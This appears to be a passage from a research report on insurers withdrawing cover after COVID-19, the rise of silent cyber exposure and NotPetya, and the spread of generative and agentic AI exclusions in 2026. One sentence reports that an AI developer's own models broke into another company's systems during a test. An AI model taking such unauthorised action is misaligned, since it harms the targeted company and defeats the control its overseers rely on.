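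The first treaties to carry the exclusions renewed on 1 April, two days after the LMA published the treaty clause. The reinsurance broker Willis Re, quoted in Hampden's *Willis Re report on April 1st renewals* (2020), found no COVID-19 exclusions in programmes that insurers had placed in good time. In programmes placed later, several reinsurers asked for an exclusion and some got it. Other insurers avoided one by assuring their reinsurers in a letter that their own policies had no exposure to COVID-19. An American insurer whose policies already had the 2006 exclusion could presumably write such a letter more easily than a British insurer with disease clauses. In the American market, some reinsurers would provide cover only with a disease exclusion, according to Law360's *Reinsurers Added Virus Exclusions At April 1 Renewals*.

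A disease exclusion in a property treaty can remove too much cover. Suppose a hotel closes because of a pandemic and burns down in a fire that a guest or night porter would have noticed. A reinsurer with a broadly worded exclusion might argue that the disease contributed to the loss. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Property Treaty Limited Communicable Disease Exclusions* (2020) announced two narrower clauses in May, LMA5502 and LMA5503, and insurers used the second to keep reinsurance for ordinary physical damage. The association's *Limited Communicable Disease Exclusion No. 3* (2020) announced a third in June for more complicated commercial risks.

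The exclusions became widespread on 1 January 2021. Insurance Journal (2021) reported that, according to the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, disease wording came up in every property renewal worldwide and capital providers usually insisted on an exclusion. Another broker, quoted in Insurance Post's *Exclusionary language around Covid-19 likely to be 'omnipresent' following 1/1 reinsurance renewals*, called disease and cyber exclusions "almost omnipresent".

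Reinsurers excluded communicable disease even though they were not short of capital. Guy Carpenter and the rating agency A.M. Best put traditional reinsurance capital at $397 billion at the end of 2020, slightly more than a year earlier, and COVID-19 losses had been less disruptive than the market feared. Reinsurers had also had new capital when they excluded terrorism. Guy Carpenter attributed the disease exclusions to the risk that a pandemic could be global and could coincide with a fall in financial markets. An insurer usually relies on the risks it covers not causing losses at the same time, but a pandemic can produce claims in every country at once and may reduce the value of the insurer's investments in the same month. In the model, M is therefore close to the whole loss.

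In Britain, insurers withdrew communicable disease cover in response to losses from COVID-19, about seventeen years after SARS. The withdrawal was unusual only because they wrote the exclusions while the losses were still occurring and before anyone knew their size. The new clauses did not apply to policies already in force.

### The British claims

The FCA brought a test case against eight insurers to settle what those policies covered. The case affected about 700 policies from more than 60 insurers, and up to 370,000 policyholders, according to Lloyd's Law Reporter's *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021).

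On 15 January 2021 the UK Supreme Court decided most of *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021) in the policyholders' favour. The court's summary sets out the central argument, which was about causation. If the country had 10,000 cases when the government closed all pubs, and three were within 25 miles of a particular pub, the insurers argued that the government would have closed the pub without those three, so they did not cause its loss. But the same is true of any other three cases, so by that reasoning no case caused the lockdown. The court held that every case in the country by the date of the closure was an equally effective cause. A policyholder with a typical disease clause therefore needed to show only one case within the radius.

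A clause that underwriters had probably priced for local outbreaks now covered a national one. The FCA's *Business interruption insurance test case* (2023) reports that by March 2023 insurers had accepted 43,027 claims and paid about £1.41 billion in final settlements, plus £295 million in interim payments on claims still open. The average final settlement was about £38,000. These figures leave out the largest commercial contracts, so the full cost of business interruption in Britain was higher.

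The rating agency Moody's expected property and casualty claims from COVID-19 to exceed $22 billion worldwide, which it considered manageable. The estimate covered many kinds of insurance, including event cancellation.

### The American claims

American businesses sued in large numbers and mostly lost. The Covid Coverage Litigation Tracker at the University of Pennsylvania, which Tom Baker directs, had recorded 2,393 cases by 2024, according to McKnight, in *COVID-19 Business Interruption Claims Four Years Later*. Its data make it possible to compare policies with and without a virus exclusion. Baker (2021), in *U.S. Covid 19 Insurance Litigation and the Future of Business Income Protection*, gave the results up to March 2021 for motions to dismiss, in which an insurer asks the judge to end a case before any evidence is heard:

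| Court | Virus exclusion in policy? | Dismissed | Allowed to continue | Share dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Yes | 18 | 11 | 62% |
| State | No | 7 | 15 | 32% |
| Federal | Yes | 125 | 5 | 96% |
| Federal | No | 56 | 10 | 85% |

The exclusion made a big difference in state courts but a small one in federal courts, where insurers without it still won most of the time. At first it had seemed decisive in both. *Second intermediate state court decision released today* (Baker, 2021) shows that by late October 2020 judges had dismissed 24 of 29 cases with an exclusion, but only 7 of 16 without one. Most federal judges then adopted the rule that physical loss requires a tangible change to the property that routine cleaning can't fix. Under that rule, a restaurant closed by a virus loses its claim whether or not its policy excludes viruses. In *In re: Erie COVID-19 Business Interruption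 Protection Insurance Litigation*, which combined the claims of 47 plaintiffs, a federal judge ruled for an insurer that did not normally use virus exclusions.

By mid-December 2021, insurers had won more than 76 percent of 176 state rulings on these motions and more than 95 percent of 570 federal ones, according to JD Supra's *COVID-19 Business Interruption Coverage Litigation*. The law firm SDV's own tracker showed that insurers won 85 percent of cases even when the policy had no virus exclusion. Most state supreme courts that have ruled on physical loss have sided with insurers. North Carolina's is an exception. On the same day in December 2024, it ruled for a group of restaurants whose policies had no virus exclusion and against a clothing chain whose policy had one.

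The table is an imperfect measure of what the exclusion was worth. Large companies were less likely to have the exclusion, so the businesses with and without it were different. A case that survives a motion to dismiss can still fail later. The tracker also misses many state cases. In January 2021 it had 380, and Baker estimated that it might lack another 553.

The figures also leave out businesses that read the exclusion and never sued. For those that did sue, claiming that the virus had been on the premises helped to show physical loss, but it also brought the claim within the exclusion. Many blamed the government's closure orders instead, which made physical loss harder to prove. Bender (2021), in *Update on Dismissals Without Prejudice*, looked at 30 cases in which a judge had dismissed the claim but allowed the business to try again. Nine of the 11 businesses without an exclusion filed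 a new version, compared with 5 of the 19 with one. The numbers are small, but they fit this explanation.

The 2006 exclusion protected American insurers, especially in state courts, though probably by less than the contrast with Britain suggests. British insurers paid because they had sold disease cover that did not require property damage. Most American insurers had never sold such cover, and the physical loss requirement would have defeated most of the claims even without the exclusion. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The COVID Year* (2021) reported, while the litigation was still under way, that the British test case had produced more cover than insurers first expected. American rulings were mixed but moving in insurers' favour, it found, with more exposure where a policy had no virus exclusion.

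### Nothing replaced the cover

Reactor owners in the 1950s knew exactly what cover they lacked, and pools were already selling a substitute when insurers excluded nuclear accidents. In the United States, nobody set up a pool or a government backstop for pandemics in the thirteen years after 2007. Part of the reason may be ISO's explanation of its exclusion, which was that property policies had never paid for disease. If so, the new clause removed no cover, and regulators and customers had no reason to ask who would replace it.

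A pool would have been of little use. The nuclear pools worked because an accident at one reactor would not affect the rest of each member's business. In a pandemic, every member has claims from everywhere, so combining their capital doesn't spread the loss. Plaza (2022) cites an estimate that losses from the pandemic were nine times those from the 11 September attacks. Realistically, only governments could cover a loss of that size.

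American legislators first tried to make insurers cover losses from the COVID-19 pandemic, which had already started, through bills considered in New Jersey, Ohio, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania. Miller Friel attributes the bills' quick defeat to lobbying. A better reason to reject them was that insurers had collected no premium for these losses and would have had to pay them out of the capital that backs fire and storm claims.

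In May 2020, Representative Carolyn Maloney of New York introduced the Pandemic Risk Insurance Act, a federal backstop for future pandemics modelled on the one for terrorism. Participating insurers would have offered pandemic cover, and the government would have paid 95 percent of losses above their deductibles, up to $750 billion a year. Insurers did not want to cover the remaining 5 percent. They supported a federal programme in which taxpayers would bear the losses and insurers would be paid to run it. Neither proposal became law.

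Baker had argued for something closer to Maloney's plan. He thought private insurers were unprepared to cover pandemic losses but well suited to assessing and paying claims, so government reinsurance of business interruption policies might be the best arrangement. He hoped the cost of litigation would push insurers towards it. He noted that European insurers, who were losing more of these disputes, were keener on a public scheme than American ones. By the end of 2021, American insurers were winning nearly all of these cases in federal court, and that pressure had mostly gone. Their wins also support Abraham and Baker's prediction that COVID-19 would change insurance less than the earlier shocks they had studied.

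It is unclear whether many businesses would have bought the cover. In 2018 Marsh, the reinsurer Munich Re and the data company Metabiota launched a policy called PathogenRX, which covered income lost to an outbreak without requiring property damage. Almost no one bought it before 2020. The organisers of the Wimbledon tennis championships were among the few customers who had insured against infectious disease, and they received a payout when they cancelled the 2020 tournament. For most companies, a pandemic was a remote danger and the premium was substantial. Governments then gave businesses emergency loans and grants whether or not they had tried to insure themselves, which must have reduced their incentive to buy cover in future.

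## Silent cyber: supervisors make insurers say what is covered

Businesses that lost pandemic cover in 2020 had almost nowhere else to buy it. But companies whose property policies stopped covering hacking and computer failures that year could buy a separate cyber policy, and many already had one. Insurers wrote their first cyber exclusions around 2001 and left large gaps in them. They took nearly two decades to close most of the gaps, and did so only when the Bank of England's insurance supervisor, and then Lloyd's of London, insisted.

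### The partial exclusions of 2001 and 2003

BMS's *London Market Cyber Exclusions* (2020), an insurance broker's guide for its customers, describes the two main cyber exclusions in London property policies, NMA2914 and NMA2915, which insurers had used since January 2001. Both excluded losses from a computer virus, whether it was introduced maliciously or accidentally, but restored cover for any fire or explosion that followed. Insurers call this restored cover a write-back. Brokers sometimes negotiated write-backs for other kinds of damage.

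Viruses had already cost businesses a lot by 2001. Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?*, from July 2019, puts the economic loss from the ILOVEYOU worm of 2000 at $15 billion. But only two of the dozen large cyber events on Verisk's list directly caused meaningful losses for the global insurance industry, and both were in 2017, so the 2001 clauses were a precaution against future losses.

Marine insurers got their own clause, CL 380, in 2003. It is short and leaves several terms undefined. BMS reports that people were still arguing in 2020 over whether it excluded only cyberattacks or also computer accidents.

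### The supervisor's warning came first

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, asked insurers, reinsurers, brokers and modelling firms about cyber risk between October 2015 and June 2016. *Cyber underwriting risk* (Moulder, 2016) reported the results to chief executives on 14 November 2016. Almost everyone agreed that silent cyber cover could produce large losses, but most firms had no robust way to measure it. Liability insurers made little use of exclusions. Aviation underwriters used none and put the risk at zero or close to it, which Moulder found concerning. Property underwriters saw how one attack on an industrial site might produce many claims, but neither they nor reinsurers used exclusions widely.

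This is hard to reconcile with BMS's account of clauses in common use since 2001. Many policies may have lacked the clauses, and the PRA may have given little weight to those that dealt with viruses and then restored cover for fire and explosion.

Moulder also thought the potential loss from silent cyber was growing. Attacks were becoming more frequent, and every well-publicised one made it harder for an insurer to argue that it had never meant its all-risks policy to cover them.

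The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) opened a consultation on the same day and received thirteen responses. It made no material changes before publishing the final version, *Cyber insurance underwriting risk* (2017), on 5 July 2017. The PRA had proposed the same rules more than seven months before NotPetya, the most expensive cyberattack insurers had seen, began on 27 June, so the statement was not a response to the attack.

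The Prudential Regulation Authority's statement told insurers to reduce their unintended exposure. It suggested that they cover the risk explicitly and charge for it, exclude it, or cap it. An insurer could still provide the cover without charging for it, but its board then had to confirm that someone had assessed the possible losses thoroughly. Boards also had to review their silent exposure at least once a year and test it against extreme events that would cause claims on many policies at once, up to those expected once in 200 years.

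In the model used earlier, the PRA's statement meant that M, the capital held against the peril, could no longer be zero. An insurer had to estimate its worst-case loss and hold capital against it, even if no loss had yet occurred.

### What NotPetya cost

NotPetya was destructive software that attackers aimed at a Ukrainian software company, Linkos. BMS says it spread to around 2,000 companies worldwide. It halted the shipping group Maersk within seven minutes and wiped almost all of the company's data, including back-ups.

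The usual figure for the total economic loss from NotPetya is the White House's estimate of $10 billion. Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, collected 93 published estimates for 24 major cyber events and judged this one the most credible for NotPetya, although he had once put the loss at $8 billion in an offhand remark. The available estimates were weak. For ten of the 24 events he found either a single estimate or several identical ones, and many estimates came from popular articles that gave no method.

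The insured loss is better documented. Property Claim Services, a Verisk unit that estimates industry losses, tracked the claims as they grew. *Petya cyber industry loss passes $3bn driven by Merck & silent cyber* (Evans, 2018) reported the unit's finding that roughly 90 percent of the loss fell on silent cover. Artemis' *Merck & silent cyber impacts drove Petya industry loss* puts the total just below $3.3 billion and gives the same 90 percent share. In July 2019 Verisk attributed about 85 percent of the loss to property policies that neither granted nor excluded cyber cover. There were also small claims under professional liability and kidnap-and-ransom policies.

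Very few customers accounted for most of these losses. The drug company Merck alone accounted for about $2 billion, of which $1.75 billion was silent cover and $250 million came from a cyber policy. Three other companies, each with losses above $100 million, together added roughly $1 billion. The main cost was lost income, which large companies' property policies often insured. WannaCry, an attack that spread the month before, did an estimated $4 billion of economic damage but cost insurers only $50 million to $60 million. Verisk says insurers lost more on NotPetya because it hit larger companies, whose property policies covered business interruption. Some insurers refused NotPetya claims under their war exclusions and fought them in court for years, so the estimates include money that insurers had not agreed to pay.

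The insured loss was small compared with ordinary catastrophes, at about a tenth of the lowest early estimate for 11 September. Verisk compared the loss, excluding its two largest claims, to a particularly severe hailstorm in a single American state. The attack was more important as proof that the supervisor had been right about where the claims would come from.

### Insurers still hesitated

Insurers responded more slowly to NotPetya than they had to the 2001 attacks. Nineteen months later, the PRA was still asking them for plans. *Cyber underwriting risk* (Sweeney, 2019) reported the results of a PRA survey from May 2018. Firms put their silent exposure in property, marine, aviation and transport policies at anywhere from zero to the full policy limits. Differences between their customers explain some of that range, but Sweeney thought much of it came from firms' differing views of the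 risk. Some firms' stress tests produced losses comparable with those from a major US natural catastrophe. Most firms were confident that their reinsurance would pay out, but they did not always have enough evidence for this.

Firms blamed difficult market conditions, pressure from brokers, and a shortage of data, models and expertise. The first two are part of c in the model, the profit lost to rivals. NotPetya had done little to lower c, because the loss fell mostly on a few very large customers and left most insurers unharmed. Sweeney accepted that the obstacles were real but thought they could be overcome, and set a deadline of mid-2019 for action plans.

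### Lloyd's bans silence

Lloyd's, the London market where syndicates of insurers compete for business, went further than the PRA. On 4 July, *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures* (Dunn, 2019) announced that every policy must either exclude or expressly cover cyber losses, whether caused by malicious acts or accidents.

It began with policies starting on or after 1 January 2020 that insured customers against damage to their own property. The first phase included 19 classes of business, from factories and power stations to yachts, fine art and livestock. Liability insurance and reinsurance treaties were to follow in two phases during 2020 and 2021.

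The change took longer to reach some customers. Agents who sold policies for a syndicate could keep the old wording until their agreement with the syndicate came up for renewal. An agent whose one-year agreement began in late December 2019 could therefore sell a one-year silent policy in December 2020 that lasted until December 2021. Where local law prevented a syndicate from changing its wording, Lloyd's told it to count the policy as covering cyber losses when adding up its exposure.

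Dunn cited the PRA's January letter and did not mention NotPetya. The omission is weak evidence that the attack was irrelevant, since every reader of the order knew about it. The order solved the problem that insurers had complained of to the PRA. A broker could no longer threaten to take a property account to another syndicate that would leave the policy silent on cyber, because no syndicate was allowed to do so from the following January. The broker could still look for a syndicate willing to grant the cover in writing, or for an insurer outside Lloyd's.

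Reinsurers had led the withdrawals from terrorism and, in many markets, from disease. With silent cyber, a supervisor acted first, then the body that runs the market, then the insurers that sell to businesses. Reinsurers came near the end, and most of the new wording for reinsurance treaties was still to come.

American insurers had received no such order. In a stress test reported in Claims Journal's *Property Insurers Exposed to $12.5B in 'Silent Cyber' Losses, Market Analysts Say* (2021), the rating agency AM Best estimated that American property insurers could still lose $12.5 billion through silent cyber cover. A loss of that size would lower the capital scores of 18 out of 579 insurers by at least one level.

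The three dates used throughout do not settle how to classify the London withdrawal. The PRA issued its warning in November 2016, the NotPetya loss came in June 2017, and general exclusion began in January 2020. If NotPetya counts as a major loss, the sequence alone would make the withdrawal loss-driven. But the PRA had asked for the change before the loss, and insurers resisted it afterwards, so the loss is a poor explanation on its own. NotPetya most likely made it harder for insurers to oppose the PRA's request.

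### What the two property clauses restore

The Lloyd's Market Association's *Property and Marine Cyber Clauses* (2019) announced four model clauses on 13 November, seven weeks before the deadline. Two were for property, and insurers could use their own wording instead if it was explicit.

LMA5400 and LMA5401 start from the same exclusion, which removes any loss that a "cyber act" or a "cyber incident" causes or contributes to, even if something else also contributed. A cyber act is an unauthorised, malicious or criminal act, including a threat or hoax. A cyber incident is an error in using a computer system, or a failure of one. The system may belong to the policyholder or to anyone else, so a fault at a cloud provider counts.

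The Lloyd's Market Association's *Property Cyber and Data Exclusion* (LMA5401) restores no cover, while the *Property Cyber and Data Endorsement* (LMA5400) restores some for accidents and some for data.

| Loss | Clauses of 2001 | LMA5400 | LMA5401 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire or explosion after a cyberattack | Covered | Excluded | Excluded |
| Fire or explosion after an accidental computer failure | Covered | Covered | Excluded |
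| Copying data from back-ups after an ordinary fire destroys a server | Covered | Covered | Excluded |
| Recreating data that has no back-up | NMA2914 only, up to a sublimit | Excluded | Excluded |

If a software error overheats a factory's furnace and starts a fire, LMA5400 covers the burned building. Lockton's *Cyber Property Damage*, a broker's summary, notes that the clause excludes the related loss of income. LMA5401 covers neither the building nor the income. If a hacker overheats the same furnace, neither clause covers any of the loss, though the 2001 clauses would have covered the fire. Neither new clause covers a claim like Merck's, for income lost when software stopped working and nothing burned.

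LMA5401 excludes the cost of lost data whatever the cause, as the last two rows of the table show. A company whose servers burn in an ordinary electrical fire can therefore claim for the machines but not for the data on them.

In other classes the same order often produced affirmative cover. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Published LMA Model Cyber Clauses* (2026) lists the association's clauses as of March 2026. The clauses for ordinary commercial property insurance are all exclusions, with or without a write-back. Those for employers' liability all affirm cover, and those for most directors' and officers' insurance affirm it in full or with limits. Moulder had anticipated this in 2016, when the market widely accepted that directors' policies should pay cyber claims because they cover a broad range of risks.

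### The market that was already there

Cyber insurance was an established product by the time Lloyd's acted. In 2016 Moulder had described it as a key growth area for insurers who faced falling prices elsewhere, and Lloyd's had separate accounting codes for stand-alone cyber policies. The availability of these policies lowered c, as the nuclear pools had, and an insurer that excluded cyber losses from a property policy might earn a second premium by selling separate cyber cover.

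Such a market also survives because cyber losses, unlike pandemic losses, usually affect one company at a time. Most claims arise from ransomware, data theft or payment fraud. These losses are frequent enough to give insurers data and customers a reason to buy, and they are spread over time. Insurers have to worry about accumulation only in the rarer events that hit many companies at once.

Munich Re's *Global Cyber Risk and Insurance Survey 2026* puts worldwide cyber premiums at nearly $15 billion in 2025. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* projects $16.4 billion for 2026, about two-thirds of it in North America. Munich Re expects about $28 billion by 2030. It calculates average growth of 15 percent a year from 2020, which implies a market of roughly $7 billion in 2020.

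The 2030 forecast looks high. Premiums would have to grow by about 13 percent a year from 2025 to reach it, but Swiss Re measures growth of 5 percent a year since 2022 and expects premiums of only $17.1 billion in 2027. Earlier forecasts were too high. *Cygenesis* (2026), by the reinsurance broker Howden Re, cites predictions of between $17.5 billion and $23.5 billion for the end of 2025.

Much of the early growth in cyber insurance premiums came from higher prices, which rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 as ransomware claims mounted. According to the NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025), American premiums grew fastest in 2021, by nearly 61 percent. In Howden Re's data, the total cover limits that large companies bought shrank in 2021 and 2022, then stayed roughly level until 2024. Premium growth is therefore poor evidence that customers replaced the cover their property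 policies had dropped.

It does show that insurers responded to bad losses by raising prices and lowering limits while continuing to insure the peril. Ransomware is still among the main causes of insured cyber losses.

The high prices attracted new capital, and prices began to fall. Swiss Re counts four consecutive years of falling rates, including declines of about 13 percent in 2025 and 5 percent in 2026. Howden Re finds that rates are still above their 2020 level. In *Soft Market, Hard Reality*, S&P Global Ratings says insurers may raise rates gradually and stay profitable, or they may keep undercharging until losses force a sharp correction like that of 2021. S&P thinks the first outcome is more likely because the fall in American rates is slowing.

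The market depends heavily on a few reinsurers. Ten of them hold about 87 percent of cyber reinsurance, according to Howden Re, a broker that earns its living by arranging reinsurance. Under a common form of cyber treaty, the reinsurer takes a fixed share of every policy, and Howden Re's *Cyber's next phase starts here* (2026) puts the average share at 47.1 percent in July 2026. If one or two of these reinsurers withdrew after a large loss, cyber insurers would quickly lose capacity. Howden Re calculates that even a loss that was not extraordinary, such as a cyber event as costly for this market as the 2008 hurricanes were for property insurers, would probably be enough to raise prices substantially.

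### Did the exercise just move losses to customers?

Policyholders can fairly complain that they lost possible cover. Before 2020, a manufacturer with an all-risks policy had at least an arguable claim if hackers caused an explosion at its plant. Afterwards, its property policy excluded the loss because the cause was a cyberattack. A typical cyber policy did not cover the loss either, because such policies cover non-physical damage, as Munich Re's *Cyber insurance* (2026) explains.

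BMS gives the example of a German steel mill where attackers took over the control systems and caused what the German government called massive damage. If its property policy had the new clauses, a mill like that would be uninsured for the damage unless it had bought special cover.

The argument for the exercise is that the old cover was less valuable than it looked, because customers found out whether they had it by suffering a loss and then suing, as companies did after NotPetya. The PRA's stated aims included greater certainty for policyholders and better control of insurers' risks. A factory owner who knows that an explosion after a cyberattack is uninsured can at least look for cover or install better safeguards.

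Insurers have also filled part of the gap. BMS, which sold such products, listed cyber policies that expressly cover physical damage, separate policies that cover what a property clause excludes, and cyber policies that pay when the property insurer refuses. The second kind usually leaves out accidents and lost data, and the second and third kinds may pay only after the property insurer has refused the claim. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Guidance Note LMA5668 and LMA5669* (2025) presents two clauses that cover physical damage from terrorism or sabotage by cyber means, up to a sublimit. One of them also covers the resulting loss of income. Both clauses appeared more than five years after the first property clauses.

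This works well for a large company with a broker and a risk manager. It helps small businesses much less, because most of them learn only that they have no cover. Swiss Re estimates that 60 to 70 percent of large corporations have cyber insurance, compared with 10 to 20 percent of small and medium-sized firms and 5 to 10 percent of the very smallest.

The largest losses also exceed what the cyber policies that replaced silent cover usually pay. Swiss Re estimates that large American companies buy an average cyber limit of about $120 million, and finds that around ten losses a year over the past five years would have exceeded it. Merck's claims on silent cover were almost fifteen times that amount. The PRA wanted silent cover to end because property insurers had been exposed to losses on that scale without pricing them, but no comparable amount of cyber cover replaced it.

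### The 2022 rule on state-backed attacks

After pushing cyber losses towards stand-alone policies, Lloyd's limited what those policies could cover. In August 2022 it ordered syndicates to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function or defend itself. Insurance Insider's *Lloyd's to require state-backed attack exclusions in standalone cyber policies* reported that the rule would apply to policies starting or renewing after 31 March 2023, unless Lloyd's agreed otherwise. Many syndicates already had such clauses. Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Insurers Must Exclude Catastrophic State-Backed Cyber-Attacks* (2022) explains that Lloyd's feared these attacks could spread as widely outside a conventional war as during one, and wanted robust clauses across the market.

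This exclusion was anticipatory, because no state-backed attack had yet caused a catastrophic loss under stand-alone cyber policies. Insurers did have a precedent in NotPetya, which the White House had blamed on the Russian military, but nine-tenths of that loss had fallen on other kinds of policy, most of which have since excluded such losses.

In its later *State backed cyber attack wordings*, Lloyd's accepted that some state-backed attacks pose no systemic risk and that syndicates could insure them in a controlled and measurable way. A company may therefore still have a claim if a state-backed group encrypts its files, but the exclusion would probably apply to an attack that disables a country's power grid.

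## How far insurers have withdrawn cover for AI by late 2026

By December 2026, American insurers could exclude generative AI from some liability policies in nearly every state. It is much less clear how often they do. The public counts are of forms filed with state regulators, and an insurer can file a form without ever attaching it to a policy. The little evidence about the policies themselves suggests that most still don't mention AI, which leaves silent cover in place.

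### What the new clauses remove

Besides bodily injury and property damage, the standard US general liability policy covers "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some copyright claims. ISO has drafted forms that remove different parts of this cover when a claim arises out of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content. Carrier Management, a trade magazine, published Verisk's description of three of them:

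| Form | Policy it changes | Claims it removes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations liability | Bodily injury and property damage |

The third form is for a separate policy that covers harm from goods a business has sold or work it has finished.

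If a restaurant's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a dish contains no nuts and the customer falls ill, CG 40 47 removes the restaurant's cover for the claim, but CG 40 48 does not. If the chatbot defames a rival restaurant, both forms remove cover for that claim.

Insurers do not have to use any of these forms. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from the insurance agents' trade association Big “I”, reports that insurers had asked for the forms, which carry a January 2026 edition date. ISO's definition of generative AI requires a machine-learning system trained on data, with "the ability to create content or responses". The three forms do not change property, workers' compensation or cyber policies.

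The clauses can still affect work done mostly by people. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, describes a contractor who uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job. If that estimate contributes to a later injury, CG 40 47 could remove cover for the claim, because the test is whether the claim arises out of AI, however small a part AI played.

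The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for liability policies that cover directors and officers, businesses accused of professional mistakes, and people who manage benefit plans. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* quotes the exclusion's definition of AI, which includes systems that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. The exclusion would therefore apply to a bank's credit-scoring model or a camera that rejects faulty parts, even though neither generates text or images.

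Hopkins (2026), in *AI and Policy Wordings*, reproduces an absolute exclusion whose text matches Berkley's. It excludes claims based on anyone's "actual or alleged" use of AI, on promises made by a chatbot, or on a failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI. It also excludes claims about a company's statements on its own AI plans, so directors whose shareholders sue them for exaggerating those plans would have no cover. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, objects that an insurer can invoke the clause if a plaintiff merely asserts that AI was involved.

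On 10 July 2026 ISO confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions by themselves. It had begun this work before OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test.

### Filings and approvals

CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It lists Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG among those actively filing. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, counted the filings state by state and found 4,078 records by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, with at least one in every state except Minnesota. An insurer that files the same form across the country can account for dozens of these records, so the count overstates how many separate decisions insurers have made.

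Seven large insurers made more than 60 percent of the generative AI filings from 1 January to 21 April, according to Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, which summarises data from Insuraviews, a firm that tracks filings. Liberty Mutual and AXA together made almost 28 percent. About 40 percent of the exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay when a claim exceeds the limit of an ordinary liability policy. Insuraviews' presenters expected insurers that sell ordinary policies to add exclusions too.

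Reported approval rates differ widely. The Information, a technology news site, reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of large insurers' requests to exclude AI. Insuraviews, with data to the same month, put approvals at just over 41 percent and refusals at under 1 percent. The difference is probably mostly due to filings still awaiting a decision. Insuraviews' figures imply that regulators approved more than 97 percent of the filings they either approved or refused. The two sources also examined different sets of filings.

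Refusals are rare on either count. According to Big "I", regulators' reasons for refusing included overly broad wording, poor definitions of generative AI and conflicts with new state laws. Insuraviews' presenters had expected more refusals for such a new clause and thought regulators saw it as an ordinary tool for managing risk. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* names Florida, Connecticut and Maryland as the states that approved the most requests. Florida had refused ISO's terrorism exclusion after the 2001 attacks. Customers were losing cover they badly wanted at the time, whereas an optional AI form removes no cover until an insurer uses it.

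Of the 4,078 records, 2,369 (58 percent) were in force by the end of July 2026, which means only that the insurer may now use the form.

### How many policies carry an exclusion

Nobody seems to know how far insurers have withdrawn cover for AI. Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms, told Carrier Management that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. AIG has said it has no current plans to use the exclusion it filed. Insurers often file forms early to start the state's review period, or to have an exclusion available for a few high-risk customers.

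Before the forms took effect, George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of the AI insurance firm Testudo, predicted that 95 percent of insurers would use them immediately. His forecast was not neutral, because Testudo gains customers when other insurers exclude AI. The forecast also appears to have been wrong. *AI liability in casualty*, by the reinsurance broker Howden Re, concludes that the United States leads the push for AI exclusions but that a softening market has slowed widespread adoption.

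Renewal dates also keep down the number of policies that exclude AI. Insurers generally change policies only at renewal, so an insurer that won approval in July 2026 and decided to exclude AI from every policy would need until the following summer to finish. The share of policies with the exclusion could therefore be low in December 2026 and much higher a year later.

The best evidence on policy wording is a survey of insurance professionals by the broker Gallagher. It found that most policies do not explicitly address AI, according to *Policy wordings written for ‘pre-AI world’*. One in five respondents had a client who suffered an AI-related loss or claim in the past year, and insurance fully covered just over half of those claims. The survey collected people's impressions rather than examining policies, so it can't reliably measure what percentage of policies address AI.

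In a July 2026 report written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, the San Francisco firm Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) estimated that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover, meaning policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI. AIUC sells policies that explicitly cover AI, so it benefits if insurers worry about silent cover.

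CSIS gives a bleaker account of insurers' retreat, based on a table that the Geneva Association published in October 2025. The table lists 14 kinds of AI risk against eight kinds of business insurance, and marks 90 of the 112 combinations "Excluded". But it appeared before the ISO forms took effect, and many of the excluded combinations were probably never insured. For example, a property policy does not pay for discrimination in hiring, whether by a manager or a computer. The table is better evidence of how many policies a business needs than of how much cover businesses have recently lost.

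Insurers have probably withdrawn further outside general liability. Fenwick finds the biggest changes in policies for directors and officers, employment practices and benefit-plan managers, where several insurers have introduced absolute exclusions. Some insurers also refuse to cover AI outputs under technology companies' professional liability policies. Cyber policies have remained the steadiest source of cover, and some now expressly include fraud that uses deepfakes. The counts of state filings also leave out most surplus-lines insurers, some of which were already using AI exclusions in 2025.

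### Reinsurers, London and supervisors

It is unclear whether reinsurance treaties generally exclude AI. Treaties are private, and most of the public evidence is forecasts. The law firm DAC Beachcroft, quoted by Reinsurance News, expected insurers to check in 2026 that their treaties matched the AI cover they were selling, and thought reinsurers might seek to exclude AI or attach conditions. Brokers publicised the terrorism and disease exclusions within weeks of the relevant renewals, so an AI exclusion in most treaties would probably have been publicised too. The lack of such reports suggests that most treaties do not exclude AI, but this evidence is indirect and does not rule out exclusions in a minority of treaties.

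Reinsurers were not in a strong position to impose an exclusion. According to Global Reinsurance, Howden Re observed that prices fell in most areas of reinsurance at the 1 January 2026 renewals, although terms were tighter than the last time prices were so low.

Some reinsurers charge more to cover AI risk. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, says reinsurers are raising their prices to account for uncertainty because the usual tests of AI models were not designed for underwriting (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*). Swiss Re and Greenlight Re are among the backers of Armilla, a firm that sells AI insurance (Araullo, 2026, *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*).

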